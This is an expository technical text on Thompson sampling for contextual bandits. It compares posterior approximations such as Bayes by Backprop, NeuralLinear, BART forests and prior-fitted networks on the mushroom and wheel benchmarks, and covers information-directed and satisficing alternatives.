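*Exploratory Creative Pre-Ranking* (Han, Moparthi and colleagues, 2026) compares a draw with a greedy choice from the same posterior, using logged traffic from Roblox's sponsored ads. Each campaign can have several versions of an ad, and the system shortlists some before a model that needs more computation makes the final choice for each user. The system scores every version with one draw from a Beta posterior. The prior for a new version comes from the results of its campaign, the advertised game and the audience.

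A shortlist's score was the highest play rate that the compute-heavy model predicted for any ad on it. The baseline was one randomly chosen version per campaign. A larger random shortlist raised the predicted play rate by 2.80%. Shortlists of that larger size raised it by 8.14% when chosen by posterior draws and by 9.51% when chosen by posterior means. The system that used posterior draws went into production after a live A/B test.

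This kind of replay favors greedy selection because the posteriors stay the same whatever the rule selects, whereas in Yahoo's replay each rule learned from the clicks it collected. The comparison therefore includes the loss from exploration, 1.37 percentage points, but none of the benefit. Wei and colleagues ran a simulation on public recommendation data in which the system learned from its own choices. They started it with very few observations of some actions, so the model sometimes got even the direction of an effect wrong. The sampling version could trail the greedy version during the first few updates, but it was ahead after about 50 of the 200 updates. Its advantage was larger when the starting data were more unbalanced.

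## Neural networks and the mushroom task

LinkedIn's marketing system draws random weights only for the last layer of its neural network and treats the earlier layers as fixed. In 2015 Blundell and colleagues proposed a way to learn a distribution for every weight in a network, and tested it on a task in which the algorithm decides which mushrooms to eat.

A neural network passes its inputs through several layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, so the network can represent curves and interactions that no programmer specified. Practitioners usually fit the weights by maximum likelihood, using gradient descent to change them in many small steps that each make the data more probable.

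Many settings of a network's weights fit the same data about equally well but give different predictions elsewhere, and a maximum-likelihood fit returns only one of them. Blundell and colleagues fitted networks to noisy points from a wavy curve. Where there were no points, the ordinary network still predicted a single curve with zero variance. In a bandit problem, the equivalent of a region without points is a kind of context in which the rule has never tried some action.

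### A mean and a spread for every weight

The exact posterior for a network's weights has no formula. Bayes by Backprop, the method of Blundell and colleagues, approximates it by giving each weight its own normal distribution, independent of the others, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i=\log(1+e^{\rho_i})$. This expression is positive for any $\rho_i$, so training can adjust $\rho_i$ freely. Writing $q$ for the approximate distribution and $w$ for the weights, training minimises

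$$\mathcal F(\mu,\rho)=\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(w\mid\mu,\rho)\,\|\,P(w)\bigr]-\mathbb E_{q(w\mid\mu,\rho)}\bigl[\log P(D\mid w)\bigr].$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, which penalises distributions that depart from the prior more than the data justify. The second term rewards distributions whose draws fit the data. The sum differs from the divergence between $q$ and the true posterior only by $\log P(D)$, which doesn't depend on $\mu$ or $\rho$. Minimising the sum, a method called variational inference, therefore finds the member of this family closest to the posterior by that measure.

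Suppose a weight has a standard normal prior and no effect on any prediction for the observed data. Only the first term then matters, and it is smallest when the weight keeps mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the data do constrain the weight, so that the log-likelihood has curvature $h$ in its direction, the best variance is $1/(1+h)$. With $h=99$, the standard deviation falls to 0.1. (Blundell and colleagues actually used a mixture of two normal distributions as their prior, one wide and one narrow.)

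A draw of the weights takes one standard normal number $\epsilon_i$ per weight:

$$w_i=\mu_i+\log(1+e^{\rho_i})\,\epsilon_i.$$

Each training step draws weights this way, computes the usual gradients for a network with those weights, and uses them to adjust $\mu$ and $\rho$. The method learns twice as many parameters as an ordinary network, but it still needs only backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients.

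The paper's steps for Thompson sampling with neural networks include picking the action that "minimises" the expected reward. This should be "maximises", as in the general version of the steps a few lines earlier.

### Which mushrooms to eat

In the mushroom task, the context is a list of a mushroom's features, taken from a public dataset that labels each mushroom edible or poisonous. Eating an edible mushroom earns a reward of 5. Eating a poisonous one earns −35 or 5 with equal probability, which averages −15. Leaving a mushroom alone earns 0, and the agent learns nothing about it.

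Eating is worthwhile only if the mushroom is at least 75% likely to be edible, since $5\times0.75-15\times0.25=0$. About 52% of the mushrooms in the dataset are edible, so eating one at random loses about 4.6 on average. If a mushroom gives a reward of 5, the probability that its kind is edible rises only from 52% to 68%, because poisonous mushrooms also give 5 half the time. An agent that maximises only the next reward would therefore refuse a second mushroom of that kind, even with a perfect posterior. A second reward of 5 would raise the probability to 81%, which is enough to justify eating.

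Blundell and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and retrained it after every mushroom on samples from the last 4,096 rounds. Averaged over five runs, the greedy version ate nothing for about the first 1,000 rounds and suddenly started eating after that. Refusing every mushroom gives up about 2.6 in reward per round, or about 2,600 over the delay. The greedy network got no new data about eating during that time, but training on refusals still changed its predictions for eating, because the action was one of its inputs and the two actions shared weights. Blundell and colleagues suggest that these changes produced exploration, which the greedy rule does not itself provide.

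The network with sampled weights ate some mushrooms and refused others from the start, and soon made almost no mistakes. An epsilon-greedy network that chose at random in 5% of rounds explored too much.

The sampling network differed slightly from Thompson sampling in that it drew the weights twice for each decision and averaged the two predicted rewards. The average of two independent draws has half the variance of a single draw. In the earlier linear example, where the site had taken action 1 nine times and action 2 never, averaging would lower the probability of trying action 2 from 0.33 to 0.27. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that averaging reduces exploration. They also note that variational methods tend to underestimate uncertainty, which could end exploration too soon, but they did not see this happen.

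### An approximation that collects its own data

In ordinary prediction, an analyst can judge an approximate posterior by comparing it with the exact one on a fixed dataset. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) explain in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* why this test can mislead in a bandit problem. Suppose a poor approximation makes the rule settle on an inferior action. The rule then collects plenty of data on that action, and the approximate and exact posteriors come to agree about it. For the other actions, both stay close to the prior. The two posteriors may therefore look very similar even though regret is already very high.

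Even a linear model can go wrong this way if the approximation ignores correlations. In the earlier example, the football articles were always videos. Here we assume 99 such articles, a standard normal prior on each of the two weights, and noise with variance 1. There are two natural ways to treat the weights as independent. One keeps each weight's exact variance. The other keeps each weight's precision, which is the matching diagonal entry of the matrix $B$, and uses its inverse as the variance.

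| Variance of | Exact posterior | Keeping the variances | Keeping the precisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| each weight | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| the sum (a football video) | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| the difference | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.02 |

Keeping the variances makes the standard deviation of the draws for a football video about ten times too large, even though the site has shown 99 of them. The rule therefore keeps experimenting with actions that it should already have settled. Keeping the precisions, as Chapelle and Li did, makes the spread nearly right for a football video but understates the uncertainty about an article with only one of the features.

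Riquelme and colleagues found that keeping the variances is much worse in practice than keeping the precisions. On the mushroom task, the exact linear posterior had 2.4% of the regret of random choice, the version that kept the precisions had 3.5%, and the version that kept the variances had 87%. The errors from keeping the variances add up across features, so nearly every draw is an implausible combination of weights. In one simulation with 20 actions, keeping the precisions beat the exact posterior.

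For a linear model, Bayes by Backprop would also keep the precisions if its training ran to completion. In a bandit it rarely does, because the data change every round and the next decision can't be delayed. Riquelme and colleagues applied Bayes by Backprop to linear models, where they could calculate the ideal result. Stopping the training early hurt performance far more than ignoring correlations did, and more training closed much of the gap to the ideal result. With generous training and the same assumed noise, Bayes by Backprop had a regret of 2,820 on the Statlog dataset, compared with 2,806 for the ideal version.

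### Other ways to draw a network

The 2018 benchmark covered most of the methods then in use for approximating a draw from a network's posterior.

An ensemble is the neural-network version of the resampling method in Bietti and colleagues' comparison, and each decision follows one network picked at random. The benchmark's default version gave all ten networks the same data, so they differed only in their random starting weights and training order. The ensemble takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single network.

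Dropout, normally used in training to prevent overfitting, switches off a random selection of units on every pass through the network. If it stays on when the network makes decisions, predictions vary randomly from pass to pass, and acting on one of them resembles acting on a posterior draw. However, dropout removes a fixed share of units, so the variation may not shrink as data accumulate.

Langevin sampling, which Anand and Liaw also used, adds random noise to gradient descent, so the weights keep moving instead of settling at the best fit. Under the right conditions, they spend time near each setting in proportion to its posterior probability, so the current weights can be used as an approximate sample from the posterior. Strictly, this requires the step size to shrink towards zero, so the benchmark included two variants that try to correct for larger steps.

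Alpha-divergence methods resemble Bayes by Backprop but use a different measure of the mismatch between the approximate and true posteriors. At one limiting value of alpha, their objective matches Bayes by Backprop's.

The last method, which Riquelme and colleagues call NeuralLinear, separates learning features from measuring uncertainty. It trains an ordinary network, takes the 100 outputs of the last hidden layer as features, and fits an exact Bayesian linear regression on them for each action. The algorithm updates the linear posterior after every round. Every 20 rounds, it retrains the network and recomputes the features for all past rounds. The regression assumes the current features are correct, so draws from its posterior leave out uncertainty about the features.

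### The 2018 results

Riquelme and colleagues ran each algorithm 50 times on each problem, with about 50,000 rounds per run on the mushroom task. They tested most algorithms with three sets of settings, one chosen by guesswork and two tuned on particular datasets. The table shows results for the guessed settings. Regret is given as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, and mean rank is a version's average position across all the datasets, among more than 50 versions.

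| Method | Mushroom regret | Wheel regret, $\delta=0.99$ | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear posterior | 2.37 | 57.86 | 13.9 |
| Linear model, epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 3.38 | 96.54 | 18.1 |
| NeuralLinear | 2.22 | 52.64 | 22.0 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 5.60 | 101.76 | 22.4 |
| Epsilon-greedy network | 4.97 | 101.42 | 23.6 |
| Greedy network | 6.68 | 104.23 | 28.7 |
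| Dropout | 5.57 | 104.25 | 30.5 |
| Langevin variant with the most added noise | 5.99 | 45.55 | 30.8 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.57 | 102.85 | 39.8 |
| Alpha-divergence | 54.17 | 103.72 | 46.6 |

Bayes by Backprop beat the greedy network on the mushroom task, as it had in 2015, but not on the other problems. On Statlog its regret was 12.61, compared with 2.85 for the greedy network, and on a dataset of forest types it was 58.19, compared with 27.74. The epsilon-greedy network ranked above dropout, both Langevin variants and Bayes by Backprop.

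Random choice on the mushroom task loses about 4.9 per round, and refusing every mushroom loses about 2.6, or about 53% as much. Alpha-divergence's score of 54 is therefore what one would expect from refusing almost every mushroom. The greedy network averaged 6.68, but its standard error implies a standard deviation of about 11 between runs, compared with less than 1 for NeuralLinear. Most of the greedy network's average regret therefore probably comes from a few runs that went badly wrong.

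The linear posteriors ranked best overall even though several datasets clearly need a nonlinear model. On Statlog, the exact linear posterior had a regret of 7.34, while NeuralLinear had only 0.91. Mean rank does not reflect the size of such differences and favours methods that are never very bad. A single surprising reward also changes a linear posterior immediately and exactly, while a network may need many training steps to reflect it.

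Riquelme and colleagues conclude that the randomness of gradient descent often provides enough exploration by itself, in which case a complicated posterior approximation is hard to justify. They say that some of their datasets need little exploration, so they designed a problem in which they could control how much is needed.

### The wheel

In the wheel task, each context is a random point in a disc of radius 1, and there are five actions. Action 1 is safe and always pays about 1.2. The other four usually pay about 1.0. But if the point is further than $\delta$ from the centre, one of the four pays about 50, and which one depends on the quadrant that contains the point. The inner disc covers $\delta^2$ of the total area, so the share of contexts with a high reward is

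$$1-\delta^2.$$

The rim contains 75% of contexts when $\delta=0.5$ and about 2% when $\delta=0.99$. The rewards have very little noise, so almost all the difficulty is in finding the large ones. Trying the other four actions a few times in the inner disc gives good evidence that action 1 is better there, and a greedy network will probably predict the same for the rim.

With $\delta=0.99$, always taking action 1 loses 48.8 in 2% of rounds, or about 0.97 per round. Random choice loses about 0.94 because it occasionally gets a large reward. On the table's scale, always taking action 1, the safe action, scores about 104. The greedy network, dropout, Bayes by Backprop and the ensemble all score between 101 and 105, so they had mostly learned to choose it. Riquelme and colleagues suspect that the networks in the ensemble all selected action 1, in which case picking one of them at random made no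 difference.

Epsilon-greedy rules do little better. A rule with $\varepsilon=0.01$ randomly picks the right action for a point on the rim about once in 25,000 rounds. A linear model scored 96.5 with this setting and improved to 74.2 with $\varepsilon=0.05$. On the mushroom task, however, $\varepsilon=0.05$ did worse than $\varepsilon=0.01$.

The wheel therefore separates rules that keep testing actions they have rarely tried from rules that only predict well. A Bayesian linear layer on network features roughly halved the regret of random choice when $\delta=0.99$, and reduced it to 11% when $\delta=0.95$. Riquelme and colleagues call NeuralLinear probably the best algorithm on this task, though at $\delta=0.99$ a plain linear posterior with a fixed noise level had 42.6% of random choice's regret and one of the Langevin variants had 45.6%. With settings tuned on Statlog, those figures rose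 to 93% and 77%. The tuned linear version still had an exact posterior, but its prior was much narrower and unsuitable for this task. Its draws for the four risky actions therefore varied less, and it explored almost as little as a greedy rule with occasional random choices.

### Two peaks and one mean

Wang and Zhou (2020), in *Thompson Sampling via Local Uncertainty*, reran part of this benchmark on eight of its problems. This time Bayes by Backprop and NeuralLinear tied at a mean rank of 4.75, ahead of only random choice. The exact linear posterior had a mean rank of 3.75. One of Wang and Zhou's own methods tied for the best mean rank, 2.5, with a method that trains a set of interacting networks. The runs seem to have been much shorter than in 2018, because the regrets are a larger share of random choice's regret. Shorter runs would hurt NeuralLinear, whose features take time to learn.

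Wang and Zhou's methods keep the network's weights fixed during a decision. They draw a short random vector whose distribution depends on the context, and feed it to the network along with the context, so the network's output varies with the vector. The rule then chooses the action with the highest output.

One version, which draws the vector from a normal distribution with independent components, did badly on the mushroom task, with 31% of the regret of choosing at random. Wang and Zhou attribute this to the two possible rewards for eating a poisonous mushroom. An inflexible distribution can concentrate on the reward of 5, which makes the mushroom seem edible. Their more flexible version had 15% of the regret of choosing at random. It mostly predicted rewards of around −30 for eating poisonous mushrooms, and so avoided them.

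But the true mean is −15, so both versions were pulled towards one of the two outcomes and away from the average of the two. The random vector seems to have captured some of the randomness in the reward itself, as well as the uncertainty about its mean. In Thompson sampling, the draw should vary only because of uncertainty about the mean, as the draw of a click probability does in the news example. Wang and Zhou's plots for a single poisonous mushroom also suggest this problem. The flexible version's spread grew at first and then stayed about the same, whereas a posterior for the mean would have kept narrowing.

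### Forests drawn from a posterior

*BFTS* (Deng, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network with decision trees, which often predict better than networks on tables of mixed data such as age, income and past behaviour. A decision tree uses yes-or-no questions to divide the contexts into boxes, and predicts one number for each box. *BFTS* uses Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add up the predictions of many small trees and place a prior on both their questions and their numbers. The prior favours shallow trees and small numbers, so that no single tree dominates the prediction.

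BFTS fits 100 trees for each action and draws from their posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. For each tree in turn, the sampler proposes a change, such as adding or removing a split, and accepts or rejects it according to how well the new forest fits the data and the prior. It then draws new leaf values from their exact normal distribution. After discarding the first 500 forests, the algorithm stores the next 500 and uses one of them for each decision. It repeats this process fewer than 75 times in 10,000 rounds, at increasingly long intervals.

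Deng and colleagues prove a Bayesian regret bound that grows as $\sqrt T$ up to logarithmic factors, but it assumes exact posterior draws, which the actual sampler does not produce. They compared separate runs of the sampler using a statistic that should be close to 1. Its median was between 1.19 and 1.90, so the runs had not fully converged to the same distribution. The decisions were more stable than the trees, and by round 10,000 the choice probabilities changed by only 3 to 8 percentage points from one stored set of forests to another. On one simulated problem, the algorithm's 95% intervals for expected reward contained the true value 94.4% of the time.

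### A network that has already learned to predict

Tan, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *PFN-TS*, avoid training during the bandit problem by using a prior-data fitted network, a large network trained in advance on synthetic datasets from a broad prior. For each synthetic dataset, the network is given some of the rows and trained to predict the outcome of another. It can then take a new dataset and predict the next outcome in one pass, without changing its weights. This approximates the prediction that Bayes' rule would give under the prior behind the synthetic data. Tan and colleagues use a general-purpose network called TabICL, whereas Zhang and colleagues' method of filling in the missing cells of the grid starts from a network trained on earlier bandit problems of the same kind.

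The network's output is a distribution for the next reward, noise included. To get a draw of the expected reward, Tan and colleagues look at how the prediction has moved as the data have grown. Let $m_i(x)$ be the predicted mean reward in context $x$ given only the first $i$ observations of an action. If the predictions follow Bayes' rule exactly, $m_i(x)$ converges to the true expected reward, so the remaining uncertainty is about how far the prediction still has to move. Typically the $i$th observation moves it by an amount with variance of about $V/i^2$. Adding up all the future moves after $n$ observations gives

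$$\sum_{i>n}\frac{V}{i^2}\approx\frac Vn.$$

For a plain average of rewards with noise variance $\sigma^2$, each new reward moves the average by $(r_i-m_{i-1})/i$, so $V=\sigma^2$ and the formula gives the usual $\sigma^2/n$.

Running the network once for every value of $i$ would take too long. Tan and colleagues therefore run it on the first 2, 4, 8 and so on observations and estimate $V$ from the moves between these sizes:

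$$\hat V=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{t_j\,t_{j-1}}{t_j-t_{j-1}}\,\bigl(m_{t_j}(x)-m_{t_{j-1}}(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Here $t_0,\dots,t_J$ are the sizes, and the draw comes from a normal distribution with mean $m_{t_J}(x)$ and variance $\hat V/t_J$. With 10,000 observations, this takes 13 runs of the network instead of 10,000. But $\hat V$ is then an average of only 12 squared moves, so even under ideal conditions its standard error would be about 40% of its value.

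The estimate can also fail, much like the greedy doctor. If every reward from an action so far has been 0, the prediction for that action hardly changes, and $\hat V$ can be far too small. This may explain the method's worst result, on the seven-action Shuttle dataset, where most actions give a reward of 0 for many rounds.

Tan and colleagues' regret bound puts a number on the feedback loop. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the largest possible difference, in round $t$, between their algorithm's choice probabilities and those of exact Thompson sampling under the network's prior. Then

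$$\mathbb E\bigl[R_{\text{PFN}}(T)\bigr]\le\mathbb E\bigl[R_{\text{exact}}(T)\bigr]+2B\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon_t,$$

where $2B$ limits the expected difference in reward between any two actions. An error in round $t$ counts for every remaining round, because a different choice leads to different data. This makes the bound very demanding. If $\varepsilon_t$ were 0.001 in every round, the last term over 10,000 rounds would come to about 50,000 times $2B$, which is five times the largest loss that the rule could possibly have. The bound shows why small errors can matter, but it can't show that the errors in practice are harmless.

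### How the 2018 order has aged

Both teams tested their methods on classification datasets, with a reward of 1 for choosing the correct class and 0 otherwise. The table shows Tan and colleagues' results, averaged over five runs of up to 10,000 rounds.

| Method | Mushroom regret | Shuttle regret | Mean rank, eight real datasets | Mean rank, eight synthetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFN-TS | 37 | 681 | 1.88 | 1.38 |
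| BFTS | 56 | 108 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| Random forest with approximate draws | 70 | 177 | 3.50 | 4.88 |
| Boosted trees with approximate draws | 81 | 183 | 3.50 | 4.25 |
| Linear Thompson sampling | 494 | 640 | 4.75 | 5.13 |
| Linear UCB | 401 | 768 | 5.63 | 6.00 |
| NeuralTS | 1,712 | 429 | 6.38 | 4.00 |

Linear posteriors no longer lead overall, but they still win when the rewards are linear, with a regret of 67 on one synthetic problem compared with 261 for PFN-TS. On the real datasets they still rank above NeuralTS, a 2021 method that estimates uncertainty from a network's gradients, much as they ranked above most networks in 2018. However, NeuralTS's poor score on the mushrooms depends heavily on how it is run. Deng and colleagues got an average of 789 over 12 runs, while its developers had reported 115. NeuralTS also beat BFTS on images of handwritten digits, which suit networks better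 than trees.

The two 2026 papers do not establish how the 2018 methods rank against each other, because neither includes Bayes by Backprop, dropout, ensembles or NeuralLinear. The two papers also share three authors and most of their test procedure, so their results do not independently confirm each other.

The 2026 mushroom task is much easier to explore than the original. It has only two classes, so the reward for either choice reveals the correct answer. Refusing a mushroom now shows whether it was safe to eat, which removes the problem that kept the greedy network refusing mushrooms for 1,000 rounds. Neither paper includes the wheel or any similar problem, so their rankings mostly reflect how well each method predicts. It is unclear how PFN-TS or BFTS would perform when large rewards are rare.

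Tan and colleagues compared three ways of acting on the same pretrained network. Drawing a reward from the predictive distribution, which includes noise, did much worse than Thompson sampling, which draws an expected reward. Acting greedily on the predicted mean was sometimes competitive when the best actions could be identified quickly, but Thompson sampling did better on harder tasks.

Both teams also used data from Drink Less, a phone app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. In a 30-day trial, the app chose at random each evening whether to send each of 349 users no message, a standard message or one from a varied set. The reward was 1 if the user opened the app within an hour. Deng and colleagues ran each algorithm through the 10,470 decisions by replay, as in the test on Yahoo's news traffic. After 1,000 decisions, they estimated that the policy BFTS had learned would get 27.0%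 more users to respond than random messages, and 5.5% more than the best competing method. After 10,000 decisions, the gain over random messages was 38.2%, but the lead over linear Thompson sampling was only 1.5%. In Tan and colleagues' replay, PFN-TS had the highest estimate at the end, but BFTS did better over shorter periods, when there was less data for estimating $V$.

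## Finding one good item among a thousand

A better approximation to the posterior helps only if acting on a posterior draw is a good way to explore. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) describes a problem where Thompson sampling explores poorly, even with an exact posterior and the right prior. In a version with 1,024 items, one item is good, and each is equally likely to be that item. In each round, the decision-maker can test any group of items. Testing a group of $m$ items gives a reward of $1/m$ if the group contains the good item and 0 otherwise. The best action is to test the good item alone, which gives a reward of 1 every time.

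In each posterior draw, exactly one item is good, so the best action under that draw is to test that item alone. A failure rules out only that item, so Thompson sampling needs about 512 rounds on average to find the good one. Testing half the remaining items together in each round finds it in 10 rounds. Total regret is about 512 with Thompson sampling and about 9 with halving.

In the first round, halving has the same expected reward as testing a single item. A single item has a 1/1,024 chance of paying 1, and a group of 512 has a 1/2 chance of paying 1/512, so both have an expected reward of 1/1,024. Acting on a maximum-likelihood fit is no better than Thompson sampling, because every remaining item fits the data equally well and the fit must pick one of them. A greedy rule that averages over the posterior assigns the same expected reward to every group of remaining items. If it broke ties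 at random, it would by luck usually test about half of them and finish in about 11 rounds.

A group of two or more items gives a reward of at most 1/2, so it is not the best action under any draw, and Thompson sampling never tests it, however informative the result would be. Upper-confidence-bound rules have the same limitation. The prior here is correct and the regret is averaged over it, so this problem differs from the under-exploration that a wrong prior or an unlucky set of weights can cause in linear problems.

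A more realistic case is a shop that repeatedly shows pages of ten products to one customer, who belongs to one of 100 types. Each product suits one type. If the shop knew the customer's type, it would fill the page with products for that type. Thompson sampling picks a type at random and acts as if it were correct, so it always shows ten products for a single type. If the customer reliably picks a suitable product, finding the right type this way takes about 50 pages on average. Showing products for ten different types on each page takes at most 10 pages. It also raises the chance that the first page contains something suitable from 1% to 10%, so Thompson sampling yields less immediate reward as well as less information.

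### Regret per bit of information

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy propose as a remedy, takes account of what each action would reveal. It measures uncertainty about the best action by entropy, which is 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely candidates. Let $\Delta_t(\pi)$ be the expected regret in round $t$ if the rule picks actions with probabilities $\pi$, and let $g_t(\pi)$ be the expected fall in entropy. The rule chooses the probabilities that minimise the information ratio,

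$$\Psi_t(\pi)=\frac{\Delta_t(\pi)^2}{g_t(\pi)}.$$

In the first round of the search, testing one item gains about 0.011 bits and has an information ratio of 89, while testing half the items gains one bit and has a ratio of 1. Both tests have the same expected regret, so information-directed sampling tests half the items.

Often the most informative action is not the one with the lowest regret, and the rule then randomises between two actions. Suppose action 1 is known to succeed half the time, while action 2 succeeds 75% of the time with probability 0.2 and 25% of the time otherwise. Action 1 has an expected regret of 0.05 and reveals nothing. Action 2 has an expected regret of 0.2. If the rule takes action 2 with probability $q$, the ratio is proportional to

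$$\frac{(0.05+0.15\,q)^2}{q},$$

which is smallest at $q=1/3$. Thompson sampling would take action 2 with probability 0.2. Another rule, the knowledge gradient, values an action by how much one result would improve the next greedy choice, and here it never tries action 2. A single success would raise the probability that action 2 is the better one only to 0.43, which isn't enough to change the greedy choice.

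The ratio also gives a bound on Bayesian regret. The expected regret in a round is $\sqrt{\Psi_t g_t}$, and the expected information gains over all rounds can't add up to more than the initial entropy $H$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb E[R(T)]\le\sqrt{\bar\Psi\,H\,T},$$

where $\bar\Psi$ is the average expected ratio. For any given posterior, information-directed sampling has a ratio no higher than Thompson sampling's, so a uniform limit on Thompson sampling's ratio gives both rules the same regret bound. This doesn't guarantee that information-directed sampling has lower regret on every problem.

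### What the calculation costs

Some distribution over at most two actions always minimises the ratio, so a program can find one by checking every pair of actions, and with $K$ actions the work grows with $K^2$. The program must also calculate each action's regret and information gain, usually by evaluating integrals over the posterior. In Russo and Van Roy's tests with success-or-failure rewards, choosing among ten actions this way took 0.011 seconds, compared with 0.000025 seconds for Thompson sampling. With 70 actions it took 0.19 seconds, more than 6,000 times as long as Thompson sampling.

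The search problem has $2^{1024}-1$ possible groups, so no program could check all the pairs. The halving solution comes from a mathematical analysis of this particular problem.

Russo and Van Roy also propose a version that takes less computation. It replaces the information gain with a variance, which measures how much an action's expected reward varies with the identity of the best action. This version satisfies the same general regret bounds but loses the advantage in the search problem. The variance is about one in a thousand for a single item and about one in a million for a group of 512, because the group's reward is so small. This version would therefore test one item at a time, as Thompson sampling does.

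### Results on ordinary problems

Russo and Van Roy also compared the rules on standard problems where Thompson sampling already works well. The table gives the average and 95th percentile of regret across runs. For the second and third problems, they used the variance-based version of information-directed sampling.

| Problem | Thompson sampling, average | Information-directed, average | Thompson sampling, worst 5% | Information-directed, worst 5% |
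|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions, success or failure | 28.1 | 18.0 | 53.9 | 51.9 |
| 10 actions, normal rewards | 69.1 | 58.4 | 126.5 | 158.1 |
| 30 actions, linear rewards | 38.0 | 29.2 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

Information-directed sampling had 15% to 36% lower average regret than Thompson sampling, but its bad runs were about as bad, and worse when rewards were normally distributed. An upper-confidence-bound rule with a margin tuned to each problem did slightly better on the last two problems, with average regret of 53.8 and 29.1.

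Russo and Van Roy left open whether their rule achieves Lai and Robbins's lower bound. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (2020) later gave a version for linear problems whose long-run regret has the best possible constant.

### Treatments that share a cause

*Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Kocaoglu and Ghasemi, 2026) extends the method to actions that intervene in a system of causes and effects. In one example, a patient's age affects both whether they take a treatment and how well they recover. The doctor can give the treatment, withhold it or leave the choice to the patient, but can't change the patient's age. The algorithm is given which variables affect which, but not how strongly, and assumes there are no hidden common causes. Results from one action then help predict the results of the others, because all three depend on the same recovery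 rates for each combination of age and treatment.

Leaving patients alone shows most directly what normally happens. But if few of them choose the treatment, giving it to them reveals more about which action is best. The algorithm calculates the information ratio separately for each context, using 1,000 posterior draws per round.

Elahi and colleagues tested information-directed sampling on three simulated problems with three, four and nine actions, running each rule 500 times. It had lower regret than Thompson sampling with the same causal model, and both did better than rules that ignored the causal structure. Each problem used one fixed set of probabilities, so the 500 runs don't show how the result would vary across problems. Their theory gives little support at this sample size, since the margin of error for the information gain is at least 1.39 nats, while the gain can't exceed 0.69.

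These tests also leave out the kind of action that Thompson sampling handles badly in the search problem, because the algorithms choose only among interventions that could be best for some set of probabilities. The improvement therefore comes from choosing better among plausible candidates.

### A million items and a hundred rounds

Thompson sampling also doesn't account for how many rounds remain, so it keeps exploring even in the last one. This reduces total reward most when there are far more actions than rounds.

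Suppose a site has 100 rounds and a million items, each with a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Trying an item once reveals its reward exactly. In practically every posterior draw, some untried item is better than everything tried so far, so Thompson sampling tries a new item in every round. Its average reward is 0.5 and its regret is about 50. A greedy rule picks the item with the highest posterior mean, which is 0.5 for any untried item, so it stays with the first item it finds above 0.5 and has a regret of about 26. Staying with the first item above 0.9 instead takes ten tries on average and has a regret of about 9.5.

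In this simple case the best possible plan has a formula. Suppose the best item so far pays $z$ and $n$ rounds remain. The site could use that item in every remaining round, or try one more and then use the better of the two. These are equally good when

$$nz=\frac12+(n-1)\,\frac{1+z^2}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad z=\frac{\sqrt n}{\sqrt n+1}.$$

The site should therefore hold out for 0.99 with 10,000 rounds left, but settle for 0.91 with 100 left, 0.83 with 25 left and 0.5 in the last round.

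*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) introduced a variant of Thompson sampling designed to find a good enough action. It draws parameters from the posterior as usual, then goes down a fixed list of actions and takes the first whose reward under the draw exceeds a chosen threshold. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) measure the benefit with discounted regret, in which a reward $t$ rounds from now counts for $\alpha^t$ of its value. With unlimited items, the discounted regret is $1/(2(1-\alpha))$ for Thompson sampling and at most $1/\sqrt{1-\alpha}$ for the satisficing variant. With $\alpha=0.99$, that is 50 for Thompson sampling and at most 10 for the variant.

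Their general bound separates the two costs of settling. If $\tilde A$ is the satisfactory action, $\tilde R$ its expected reward and $R^*$ the best expected reward, then

$$\text{discounted regret}\le\frac{\mathbb E[R^*-\tilde R]}{1-\alpha}+\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma\,I(\tilde A;\theta)}{1-\alpha^2}}.$$

The first term is the reward lost by using a good action forever instead of the best one. The second is the reward lost while finding that good action, where $I(\tilde A;\theta)$ is the information needed to identify it and $\Gamma$ is a discounted average of the information ratio for that target. Identifying the best of a million items takes about 20 bits, while identifying the first item above 0.9 takes 4.7 bits however many items there are.

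Russo and Van Roy also apply the idea to a site with an enormous number of advertisements, where each ad's revenue depends partly on features it shares with other ads and partly on an effect of its own. A linear model that ignores the separate effects can settle on a poor ad. Trying every ad would take too long, so they aim for the first ad with the best features and a good enough effect of its own. Anyone applying the method must choose the threshold for "good enough", and a threshold that suits 100 rounds is too low for 10,000.

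Information-directed sampling doesn't take the horizon into account either, but this seems to matter less on ordinary problems. In the test with normal rewards, its regret over 10 rounds was 9.8, compared with 9.2 for the knowledge gradient, which uses the number of rounds. Over 2,000 rounds, its regret was 68.4, compared with 80.0 for the knowledge gradient.

### Planning every round in advance

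In principle, a decision-maker with a prior can compute the Bayes-optimal plan, which has the highest expected total reward of any plan. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last round, finding the best action in each round for every record that could have accumulated by then. With 100 patients, there are about 4.6 million possible tallies of cures and failures for two treatments, and about $3\times10^{22}$ for ten.

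John Gittins found a much simpler form of the best plan for one class of problems. Each action gets an index, which is the steady, known reward that would be as attractive as the option to use that action. The optimal plan always takes the action with the highest index. With uniform rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, an untried item has an index of 0.91 and a tried item's index is its own reward. The plan therefore keeps trying new items until one has a reward above 0.91, which is a satisficing rule. Its discounted regret is 9.1, compared with 50 for Thompson sampling.

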